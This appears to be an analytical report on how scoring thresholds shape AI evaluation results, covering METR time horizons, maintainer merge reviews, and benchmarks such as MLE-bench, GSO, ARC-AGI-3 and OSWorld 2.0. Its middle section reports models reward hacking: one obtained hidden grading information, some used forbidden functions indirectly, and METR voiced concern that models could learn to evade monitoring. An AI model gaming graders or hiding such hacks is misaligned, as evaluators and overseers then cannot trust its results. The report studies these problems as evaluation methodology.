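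After this correction, the choice of curve mattered less. Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes across four curves. With private tasks only, it ranged from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes across the same curves, less than half the published figure.

These results are within METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which Lee reported as 5 to 66 hours. METR says the results of most reasonable alternatives are too. But METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs while keeping task lengths and success thresholds fixed. The small number of tasks therefore makes the intervals wide, and they do not include uncertainty about where the thresholds should be.

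### Effects on the 80% horizon

The 80% horizon depends more on tasks that an agent usually completes, so stricter thresholds on long tasks should affect it less. In the two-point example, the 80% horizon does not move. A real curve is fitted to many tasks at once, so changes at the long end usually affect the whole curve somewhat.

Removing the public tasks generally changed the 80% horizons more than the 50% ones, so the 80% horizon isn't a safer measure overall. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon fell by about a quarter, from 70 to 51 minutes (own calculation from METR's figures), while its 50% horizon fell by 40%.

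Noise in the task lengths also tends to lower the 80% horizon. If METR labels a three-hour task as 30 minutes, many models will fail it, and each failure will look like unreliability on short tasks. Labeling a short task as long has less effect, because a success on that task does little to raise the success rate near the 80% horizon.

Fitting a different curve or correcting for noise would shorten recent models' time horizons at 50% reliability and lengthen them at 80%. Stricter thresholds on long tasks would also narrow the gap between the two horizons, by making the curve steeper.

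### The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI. In this range, a small improvement in an agent's pass rates can therefore lengthen its time horizon considerably.

Suppose difficulty rises only a fifth as fast in the flat region as elsewhere (an invented figure), and an agent with a five-minute horizon improves from passing 50% of five-minute tasks to passing 55%. With the average slope of 0.87 and METR's formula, its horizon would rise to 6.3 minutes. In the flat region, the same improvement would raise it to about 16 minutes (own calculation). A small change in scoring that raised the agent's pass rate by five points would have the same effect.

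The choice between a straight line and a flexible curve matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now several generations old. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some of these models, made with a flexible curve, fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. Their curve also predicts results on held-out tasks better than a straight line does, and much of the improvement comes from these models.

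Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a measure of each AI's ability that is not expressed in human time. After rescaling, this measure was almost identical to METR's time horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its conversion into minutes is poor.

Difficulty could also level off among the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason to assume it will keep rising at the same rate on tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours. If it rises more slowly, scoring choices will affect the horizons of the strongest models even more.

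### Levels and doubling times

A scoring choice that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor changes the level of the trend but not the doubling time. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, with a doubling time of 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving all horizons would delay that date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

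Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon because many errors affect all models in the same direction. For example, if the suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model looks better. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* also defends the trend, arguing that it rests on six years of results and on exponential trends in other datasets, not just on the few tasks near the newest models' horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth.

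Success thresholds on long tasks, by contrast, don't affect all models equally. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail these tasks at any reasonable threshold. Changing the threshold only affects the results of models that score near it, and in any given year these tend to be the newest ones.

The effect of continuous scoring on the doubling time depends on how long a period the trend covers. From GPT-2's two seconds to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, the horizon doubled almost 11 times. If the effect of continuous scoring grew steadily from nothing for GPT-2 to a doubling of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, there would be almost 12 doublings in the same time, and the doubling time would fall from 212 days to about 194. Over a shorter period with five doublings, one extra would reduce the doubling time by a sixth (own calculations). The possible acceleration since 2024 remained under continuous scoring. Kwa and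 colleagues report that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run trend under both scoring methods, though the gap was hard to distinguish from noise.

When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it changed the tasks and some of the human times. METR reports that the doubling time over the whole period barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Changing the success thresholds on long tasks would probably also affect the recent trend more than the long one.

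Kwa and colleagues found a larger effect when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from open-source projects. Its task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer already familiar with the code would need. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

Models probably appeared to improve faster on SWE-bench Verified because the time estimates for its easiest tasks were the furthest off. Four tasks labelled as taking less than 15 minutes took METR's baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. These underestimates shortened the horizons of weak models, which mostly complete easy tasks, much more than those of strong ones. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon nearly eight times as long on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's was slightly shorter on METR's tasks.

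### The lack of a threshold sweep

None of these results isolates the effect of raising or lowering the success thresholds. METR does not appear to have published a test that varies them, and its March 2026 note does not include one. The robustness checks that Kwa and colleagues list include fitting different trend curves, adding noise to the human times, using only each task's best or worst baseline, removing RE-Bench, and weighting task families differently. The only check on the scoring itself is the continuous-scoring test, which removes the thresholds instead of moving them.

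METR has made its analysis code and data public, and its repository may contain variants of the analysis it has not written up. Testing a range of thresholds on RE-Bench would require only the raw scores from the agents' runs. On HCAST, it would also require new task lengths, which would be hard to get from human runs that stopped at the target score.

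## Deciding whether a run above the threshold is a real success

An agent can reach the human level without doing the work, either by exploiting a flaw in the grader or because the grader checks only part of what the work requires. Evaluators can't tell this from the raw score, so they have to look at the runs themselves. For one recent model, the time horizon changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how evaluators treated doubtful runs.

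### How METR reviews agent runs

One evaluation on METR's task suite produces about 1,000 runs. METR searches them for possible reward hacking, by hand and automatically, with language models and keyword searches. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any new scores before METR fits the time horizon. METR also checks whether the agent had a large enough token budget, since an agent that runs out of tokens may fail a task it could have finished.

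Reviewers need a rule for telling a hack from a clever solution. In a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. Whether a strategy is disallowed depends on the task's instructions. The backtesting task, for example, requires a 30-fold speed-up with all of the tool's functions intact. If an agent reached a 35-fold speed-up by removing a function that the grader never calls, a reviewer could overturn the success because the instructions require that function to remain. If the instructions had required only speed, the same run would be legitimate. METR believes that the wording of instructions and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

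Any hack that reviewers miss stays in the data as a success. One RE-Bench task forbids certain programming functions, and agents sometimes used them indirectly, in ways that an automatic check couldn't detect. Kwa and colleagues say this did not meaningfully affect their results. METR worries that further training could teach models to evade monitoring, which would make hacks harder to detect. A fall in flagged runs could then mean either that models hack less or that they hide it better.

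### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In some runs, the model obtained grading information that the task was supposed to keep hidden. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
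| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The longest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the shortest, 11.3 hours (own calculation), whereas the choice of tasks often changes a horizon by only a factor of two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the shortest estimate is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, and that the longest is nearly seven working weeks.

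METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Two of them are far above 16 hours, the point beyond which it distrusts its task suite. Each interval assumes a single scoring rule, so none of them includes the uncertainty about which rule is right. The first two intervals overlap between 13 and 40 hours, but this is weak evidence that the true horizon lies there, because both estimates use many of the same runs.

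METR therefore judged the model instead by benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and by the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### What the three rules assume

The rules differ in what they imply about how the agent would have done on the same task without the exploit. Counting hacked runs as failures implies that it would have failed every time, while counting them as successes implies that it would have succeeded every time. Discarding them implies that it would have succeeded as often as it did in its honest runs on that task.

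In an invented example, an agent makes six attempts at an eight-hour task. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in one, and hacks the grader in three. The implied horizons come from the time-horizon formula with a slope of 0.6, which is about the slope for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Treatment of the three hacked runs | Assumed honest success rate in those runs | Pass rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
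| Failures | 0% | 2 of 6 | 2.5 hours |
| Discarded | 67% | 2 of 3 | 25 hours |
| Successes | 100% | 5 of 6 | 117 hours |

If the agent would have succeeded honestly in one of the three hacked runs, its pass rate would be 50% and its implied horizon 8 hours, which none of the rules gives. Detection errors matter just as much. If reviewers counted two of the hacks as failures but missed the third, it would count as a success and raise the horizon from 2.5 hours to 8.

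METR's standard rule makes sense for someone who wants to delegate work, because a hacked run doesn't deliver the work, even if the agent could have done it. But the rule is a conservative measure of capability. A model that could have finished the task but took a shortcut gets no credit, so an evaluator deciding which safeguards it needs might underestimate the model.

Counting hacks as successes gives an upper limit, but the result is hard to interpret as a time horizon. An exploit may take considerable skill, but the task length measures how long people needed to do the intended work, not how long they would need to find the exploit.

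Whether discarding hacked runs is fair depends on when the agent hacks. If it uses any flaw it notices, regardless of how the work is going, its honest runs may be a reasonable sample. If it hacks mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that went well, and the pass rate is too high. If the agent hacked the grader in every run of a task, discarding those runs also removes the task entirely. GPT-5.6 Sol's results had no data left for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

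An evaluator can replace some of these assumptions with data by repairing the flaw and rerunning the agent. It would then have to check whether the repair also affects earlier models' results, to keep the comparison fair. On HCAST, evaluators don't have to choose between discarding and failing human runs that break the rules, because neither invalid nor failed human runs count towards a task's length.

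### Passing the tests without finishing the job

An agent that follows every rule can still pass with incomplete work. Kwa and colleagues note that automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. In its January 2026 note, METR adds that AI developers can train on anything a program can grade. To build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at all, evaluators would essentially have to make them more realistic than the developers' tasks, which is hard.

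METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared algorithmic scoring, in which a program runs tests, with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the whole result is usable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. For algorithmic scoring, METR used the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions and did not show these tests to the agent. In several runs, the agent found the original human solution online. METR discarded these runs, although it counts cheating as failure when calculating time horizons.

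The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). This is close to the 43% that METR's formula predicts for a 1.3-hour task, given the model's 59-minute horizon and a slope of 1 (own calculation). Judged by the tests, these real issues were therefore about as hard for the agent as METR's tasks of similar length.

METR then reviewed one randomly chosen run on each of 15 issues and judged whether the maintainers could merge the code without substantial extra work. None of the 15 solutions met this standard, including the four that had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other code quality problems. One of them didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four solutions,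 about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the work themselves.

A merge threshold would therefore have lowered the pass rate from 38% to zero. The time-horizon formula can't give a finite horizon when every run fails, so the result would only show that the agent's horizon was shorter than these tasks.

However, four passing solutions is a very small sample. If half of all solutions that passed the tests were mergeable, there would be a 6% chance that none of these four was (own calculation). The two projects also have unusually high standards for tests and documentation, and METR used a basic agent that it had spent only a few hours instructing. METR suggests better instructions could close some of the gap.

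### Asking maintainers whether they would merge the code

In a larger study by METR (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pull requests covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, all from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects.

METR asked the maintainers to review the code as they normally would, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written it. It also told them to ignore missing tests, an instruction that favoured the models. In the main analysis, a model's solution had to pass both the benchmark's automatic tests and the maintainer's review.

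The models passed the automatic tests 34.9 percentage points more often than the maintainers would have merged their code. But the maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% scores 50%. This reduces the average gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

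METR also tried a lower threshold, which a solution met if the maintainer considered it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

| Standard | Human solutions that meet it | AI solutions that meet it (own calculation) | AI rate as a share of the human rate (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the automatic tests | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| At least 80% of the way to mergeable | about 85% | 34% | 40% |
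| Maintainer would merge it | 68% | 23% | 33% |

People's results fall as the standard rises, but the models' results fall faster. Part of the drop from 58% to 23% reflects how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were, and without the human solutions for comparison, a reader might attribute all of it to a weakness of the models.

The maintainers rejected some code for its style, but they also rejected solutions that passed the tests yet broke other parts of the project or failed to fix the issue. The merge threshold also hid some progress. Claude Opus 4 was hardly more likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce mergeable code, but more of its failures passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

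METR also calculated time horizons under both standards.

| Model | 50% horizon with automatic tests | 50% horizon with merge decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 has a longer time horizon than Claude 3.7 Sonnet when automatic tests decide success, but a shorter one when maintainers' merge decisions do. These horizons are rough because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, so METR had to extrapolate. METR is confident only that the tests give much longer horizons than the merge decisions. The maintainers' scores appeared to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when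 METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that the tests in open-source projects often check for one specific change, so they may reject other valid solutions. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. To check this assumption, it had the maintainers review 31 failed solutions to 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid code. METR did not select these solutions at random, so the true error rate could be higher.

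### A graded judgement with a natural threshold

In the earlier experiment on METR's own code repository, maintainers could merge the solutions they scored 0.75 or 1, but not those they scored 0 or 0.25. Any threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.75 therefore counts the same solutions as successes. The difficult judgement becomes whether a solution's flaws have to be fixed before merging, rather than where to put the threshold.

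An average score on this scale also doesn't determine how many solutions were mergeable. On one issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) averaged 0.45 over five runs. Since only four scores are possible, either two or three of its solutions were mergeable, for a pass rate of 40% or 60%. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 over six runs on the same issue, so five or six were mergeable (own calculations).

The reliability of a threshold based on judgement depends on who applies it. Kwa and colleagues had both maintainers and outside contractors score solutions. The correlation between different maintainers' scores was 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors. Contractors also took 8 minutes per solution, compared with 3.5 for maintainers.

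These percentages are correlations, not the share of cases in which two people agreed. Suppose one maintainer scores four solutions 0, 0, 0.75 and 0.75, and another scores them 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.25. Their scores correlate perfectly, but they disagree about whether to merge two of the four. A high correlation shows that maintainers rank solutions similarly, but they may still disagree about which ones to merge. An evaluator who uses this threshold should also report how often reviewers make the same merge decision.

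Human grading is hard to scale. At 3.5 minutes each, 1,000 runs would take a maintainer about 58 hours to grade (own calculation), and solutions to longer tasks would probably take more time to review. Maintainers' expertise is also specific to their own projects, so an evaluator can't hire one group of them to grade every task in a varied suite.

### Holding people to the same standard

If agents have to produce mergeable code, the people they are compared with should have to as well. Many HCAST baseliners who reach the target score might also submit code that a maintainer would reject. For example, the outside baseliner who scored 0.25 in the repository experiment would fail at a threshold of 0.75, so that run couldn't be used to set the task's length.

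Suppose, with invented numbers, that people need 60 minutes to pass a task's tests and 90 minutes to produce mergeable code. An agent passes the tests in 50% of its runs but produces mergeable code in only 20%. With a slope of 1, its implied horizon is 60 minutes by the tests. If the evaluator applies the stricter standard only to the agent, the horizon drops to 15 minutes, because the task still counts as 60 minutes of work. If people have to meet the stricter standard too, the horizon is 22.5 minutes, because the task now counts as 90 minutes of work. That is still far below 60 minutes, but applying the stricter standard only to the agent makes its horizon a third lower than it would be under the matched standard.

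METR's horizons based on merge decisions may have a similar problem. METR used the benchmark's existing time estimates for both standards, although it had also asked the maintainers how long they would need to write a proper pull request from scratch. If the maintainers' estimates were longer, using them would lengthen the horizons based on merge decisions.

In describing these horizons, METR also doesn't mention adjusting for the human merge rate of 68%. If it didn't adjust, the 50% level is stricter than half the human rate, which would be 34%. Measuring Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 34% would raise it from 8 to about 17 minutes, assuming the average slope of 0.87 from METR's own tasks (this report's calculation). That is still only about a third of the 50 minutes it gets when scored by automatic tests.

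METR acknowledges that even the adjusted merge rates don't compare people and models under equal conditions. Human developers usually revise their code after feedback, while the models had one attempt. The 47 human solutions were the versions the projects had finally accepted, so people's first drafts might have had a merge rate below 68%. A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same reviewers and chances to revise, and measure how long each takes to produce code that a maintainer accepts. METR suggests a future study along these lines.

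## Human thresholds in other AI evaluations

METR timed people against a target score for HCAST, but few other AI evaluations do this. Most get their human reference differently, which affects what a success means.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) compared agents with the entrants of past machine-learning competitions. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain et al., 2025) compared them with developers who had sped up real software. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) had members of the public play games they had never seen. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) had people complete long computer tasks, but only to check the tasks and estimate how long they take.

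| Evaluation | Raw score | Human reference | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Each competition's own measure | The competition's leaderboard | Success if the entry would have won a medal |
| GSO | Running time of the agent's code | One expert's improvement to the same code | Success if the code is correct and at least 95% as fast as the expert's |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Actions used to complete a level | The median player among those who completed the level | Human actions divided by agent actions, squared and capped |
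| OSWorld 2.0 | Points for checkpoints met | None for the score, but people completed every task | Success only with full points |

### Medals on MLE-bench

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants train a model on the competition's data and submit its predictions, and Kaggle ranks them on a leaderboard. Chan and colleagues took 75 past competitions, gave agents up to 24 hours for each, and worked out where each agent's entry would have ranked. A run succeeds if the entry would have won at least a bronze medal.

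Medals make results in unrelated units comparable, but the cut-off depends on the size of the competition. With fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% win at least bronze. With 250 to 999 teams, the top 100 do, and with 1,000 or more, the top 10% do. Kaggle's sliding scale is meant to make a medal about equally hard to earn in every competition. A randomly chosen human team would pass only 10% to 40% of the time (own calculation), so a pass rate of 100% is far above that of a typical entrant. Chan and colleagues compare a 100% pass rate to the record of the very best competitors, and found only nine people who had won medals in 75 different competitions.

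The paper also reports how the same runs did against other thresholds. These results are for two OpenAI models, both using AIDE, software that repeatedly prompts a model to improve its entry.

| Threshold | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Valid entry | 82.8% | 54.9% |
| Better than the median team | 29.4% | 14.4% |
| Any medal | 16.9% | 8.7% |
| Gold medal | 9.4% | 5.0% |

o1-preview reached "human level" in 29% or 9% of its runs, depending on the human threshold. But at each of the three thresholds, it passed about twice as often as GPT-4o.

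More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold. In a competition with 1,000 teams, Kaggle's rules give 100 medals, of which only 12 are gold, so raising the threshold from bronze to gold would remove 88% of the human successes, compared with 44% of o1-preview's (own calculations). Chan and colleagues found that agents could score well where a well-known approach works, but struggled to find and fix their own mistakes.

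The leaderboards also reflect what people achieved with the tools available at the time. Agents can use newer methods than many of the entrants had, which makes it easier to rank highly on an old leaderboard. Chan and colleagues mention this as a caveat, and add that they had to create new test data for many competitions.

Agents have improved a lot since 2024. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports medals in 43.56% of the 75 competitions and gold medals in 22.67%. Its overall medal rate is higher than that of an average human team in a competition of any size. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71%, but this is six medals in seven competitions, with one run each. The seven came from the 22 competitions in the benchmark's easiest group, and one different result would have changed the rate by 14 percentage points. The two agents' medal rates are therefore not comparable.

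### Matching an expert's speed-up

For GSO, Shetty and colleagues searched the histories of 10 open-source projects for changes that made the code much faster. They turned 102 of these changes into tasks. An agent receives the old version of the code and a performance test, and has up to three hours to speed up the code. To succeed, it must keep the code correct and reach at least 95% of the speed of the expert's version.

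Suppose an expert cut a program's running time from 10 seconds to 2 (invented numbers). To pass, an agent has to reach about 2.1 seconds. If it reaches only 4 seconds, it fails, even though it has made the program 2.5 times as fast and saved 75% of the time the expert saved.

Most tasks involve several tests, so the score also depends on how the speed-ups are averaged. If an agent's code runs one test 1,000 times as fast as the expert's version and another at a tenth of the expert's speed, the geometric mean is a tenfold speed-up, which would easily pass. Shetty and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is 0.2 in this case, so the agent fails. They chose it because agents produced such lopsided results, for example by adding a shortcut that only works for certain inputs.

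For each task, Shetty and colleagues use a single developer as the human reference, selected because that developer's attempt succeeded. Other experts may have tried to speed up the same code and given up. The threshold is therefore closer to the best human run than to the average one, and nobody knows how often a second expert would reach it. Nobody timed the developers either, so converting the results into a time horizon would require new human runs.

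In the 2025 results, every model passed less than 5% of tasks on a single attempt. When Shetty and colleagues counted correct code at any speed, Claude 4.0 passed 70% and o4-mini 45%. At least nine in ten of Claude 4.0's correct solutions were too slow to pass (own calculation). The speed requirement also narrowed the gap between the two models from 25 percentage points to less than five. These models are now several generations old, but the comparison shows how much a speed requirement can lower a score.

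*KernelBench* (2025), a test of writing GPU kernels, scores models with a threshold *p* that can be varied. Its measure, fast_*p*, is the share of tasks on which a model's kernel is both correct and more than *p* times as fast as the reference. At *p* = 0, this is the share of correct kernels. Suppose a model writes one incorrect kernel and four correct ones, which run at 0.6, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4 times the reference's speed (invented numbers). Its score is 80% at *p* = 0, 40% at *p* = 1 and 20% at *p* = 2. A reader who sees all three scores can tell that the model usually writes working code and sometimes writes fast code. *HPC-Bench* (2026), which covers high-performance computing, plots similar measures against the threshold, so readers can choose their own.

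The reference in KernelBench is PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, rather than a person working on the task, so beating it is not the same as beating an expert who has a day to write the best possible kernel. The reference also varies between evaluations that use the same formula. In *D2K-Bench* (2026), it is the first correct kernel by another AI model, Fable 5. A kernel that is 1.5 times as fast as the reference in one benchmark may therefore be slower than the reference in the other. A large speed-up over slow code means little, so *FastKernels* (2026) checks its reference code against the software that companies use.

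### Efficiency relative to people on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. Each game gets harder from level to level. The raw score is the number of actions a player uses to complete a level.

Under ARC Prize's scoring rules, an agent's score for a completed level is the human number of actions divided by the agent's, squared. An agent that completes a level with twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25% for that level, and one that uses ten times as many earns 1%. Without the squaring, these scores would be 50% and 10%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

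As a result, an agent can make visible progress and still score close to zero. Suppose an agent completes only the first level of every five-level game, using 3.7 times as many actions as the human baseline. It would complete 20% of all levels but score 0.5% (own calculation), the same score as the best model in the April 2026 version of the paper.

#### The revision of April 2026

The March version of *ARC-AGI-3* used the second-best of about ten players as the human baseline for each level and capped the score for each level at 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median player and raised the cap to 115%.

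| | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Second-fewest actions | Median actions |
| Highest score for one level | 100% | 115% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. On at least one level, an early blind choice could make the lowest number of actions unachievable, so a strict baseline partly measured luck. And a player who missed the baseline on one level couldn't score 100%, even if they did far better than the baseline on every other level, because the extra efficiency earned nothing.

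The higher cap fixes the second problem. An agent now reaches the maximum of 115% for a level by using 7% fewer actions than the baseline. If it does this on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can use almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%. With the old cap and the same baseline, it would have scored 90% (own calculations). ARC Prize still limits the score for the whole game to 100%.

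These figures assume that the cap applies after squaring, as in the official scorer's formula, which *VISTA* (2026) reproduces. The March formula applied the cap before squaring, which made no difference when the cap was 1 but would allow a level score of up to 132% with a cap of 1.15.

The median baseline differs less from the second-best-player baseline than it may seem to, because ARC Prize takes the median only over players who completed the level and, when their number is even, uses the slower of the middle two. If two or three people completed a level, the baseline is therefore still the second-best player. If more people completed it, the difference can be large. For example, if the median player needed 41% more actions than the second-best, an agent's score for that level would double (own calculation). Opus 4.6's total score rose by the same factor.

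However, the new rules can't explain the whole change in the ranking. The median player never uses fewer actions than the second-best, and the cap went up, so rescoring the same run can't lower its score. GPT-5.4's score fell, so ARC Prize must also have changed something else, such as the runs or the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on the same day as the new rules, although the scores in the paper come from a separate set of private games. Every model scored half a percent or less, so the change of leader is very weak evidence about which model was better.

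#### What "human level" leaves out

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical player did. In its data for the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42% (own calculation). One game had 14 players, and only 2 completed it.

The human baseline also excludes people who didn't complete the level, much like METR's rule for task lengths. An agent that matches the baseline is as efficient as the median successful player, and on a hard level it may be more efficient than most of the people who tried.

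momom2, a forum user, calls the contrast between 100% for people and below 1% for AI "basically p-hacking" and objects that the paper doesn't report people's average score. The objection to the headline comparison is fair. The human figure shows whether at least two people could complete a game, while the AI figure is an average of squared efficiency. A fair comparison would score all the human attempts, including the failures, with the formula used for agents. People would probably still have been far ahead in March, since they completed 42% of the public games in full, but they would not have scored 100%.

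momom2 also argues that the score is close to a binary measure of whether an agent matches the best humans. This is less convincing. An agent that uses 50% more actions than the baseline still gets 44% for the level, and later models have had scores all over the range.

### Full completion and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, bank records and an earlier report. The tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The grader checks the final state of the files and websites on an average of 27 points per task. The benchmark's main measure counts only tasks with a full score, and its second is the average score.

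| Model and setting | Full completion | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |

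On the same runs, the best configuration looks one-fifth of the way towards completing this work when scored by tasks completed, and more than halfway when scored by partial progress. The choice of score also affects the ranking. With several actions per step, Opus 4.7 completed 40% more tasks than GPT-5.5, yet its partial score was slightly lower, because GPT-5.5 got further on the tasks it didn't finish. With one action per step, the two Claude models had almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.8 completed a third more tasks.

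Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of the tasks. If it had met each of 27 checkpoints independently 55% of the time, it would have completed almost none (own calculation). It must have met all the checkpoints on some tasks and missed many on others, so a slightly more lenient threshold would probably not turn most of its failures into successes.

The measures would also give very different time horizons. Even on tasks under 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed only 20–24%, so their 50% horizons would be well below 45 minutes. With partial credit, both models average about 50% on tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours, which would suggest a horizon near that length.

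Which measure is better depends on whether unfinished work has any value. An accounts department may return an expense claim with one wrong amount, but a mostly finished video edit could still save hours of work.

OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are partial scores, on a later version of the benchmark with only the tasks that work offline. They are not directly comparable with the 20.6% for Opus 4.8, because most of the difference could come from the change of measure. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests another agent system on the same benchmark, defines both measures side by side, so readers can tell them apart.

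### Models far above the human threshold

In September 2026, six months after the best model had scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% using a set-up with OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard set-up, so the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%.

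The two set-ups also show how scoring against a human threshold can make results near the top hard to distinguish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for six levels of reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it acts). The scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's features, where the highest effort level doesn't have the highest score. An evaluator who saw only the second set of scores might conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters.

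At its highest effort level and with OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Under the squared formula, using half as many actions as the human baseline would score 400%, but the cap reduces this to 115%. A later model that needed only a quarter of the human actions would also score 115%. The cap prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score, but it also hides progress beyond the human level.

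The raw counts still contain this information. ARC Prize published Astra's actions per level next to the score, and *VISTA* reports total actions to separate runs with equal scores. On GSO, Shetty and colleagues keep the speed-up as a secondary measure for solutions that beat the expert. MLE-bench is more limited, because no entry can rank higher than first place, but its graders also return each competition's raw score.

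Evaluators can also raise the threshold, which KernelBench's formula makes easy. Once most kernels pass *p* = 1, an evaluator can report *p* = 2 or *p* = 5, but the result is no longer a comparison with the original reference level. If the scoring rule is strict from the start, scores can be too low to distinguish models. In the first ARC-AGI-3 results, all the models were so close to zero that the score barely separated them, though the number of completed levels might have.

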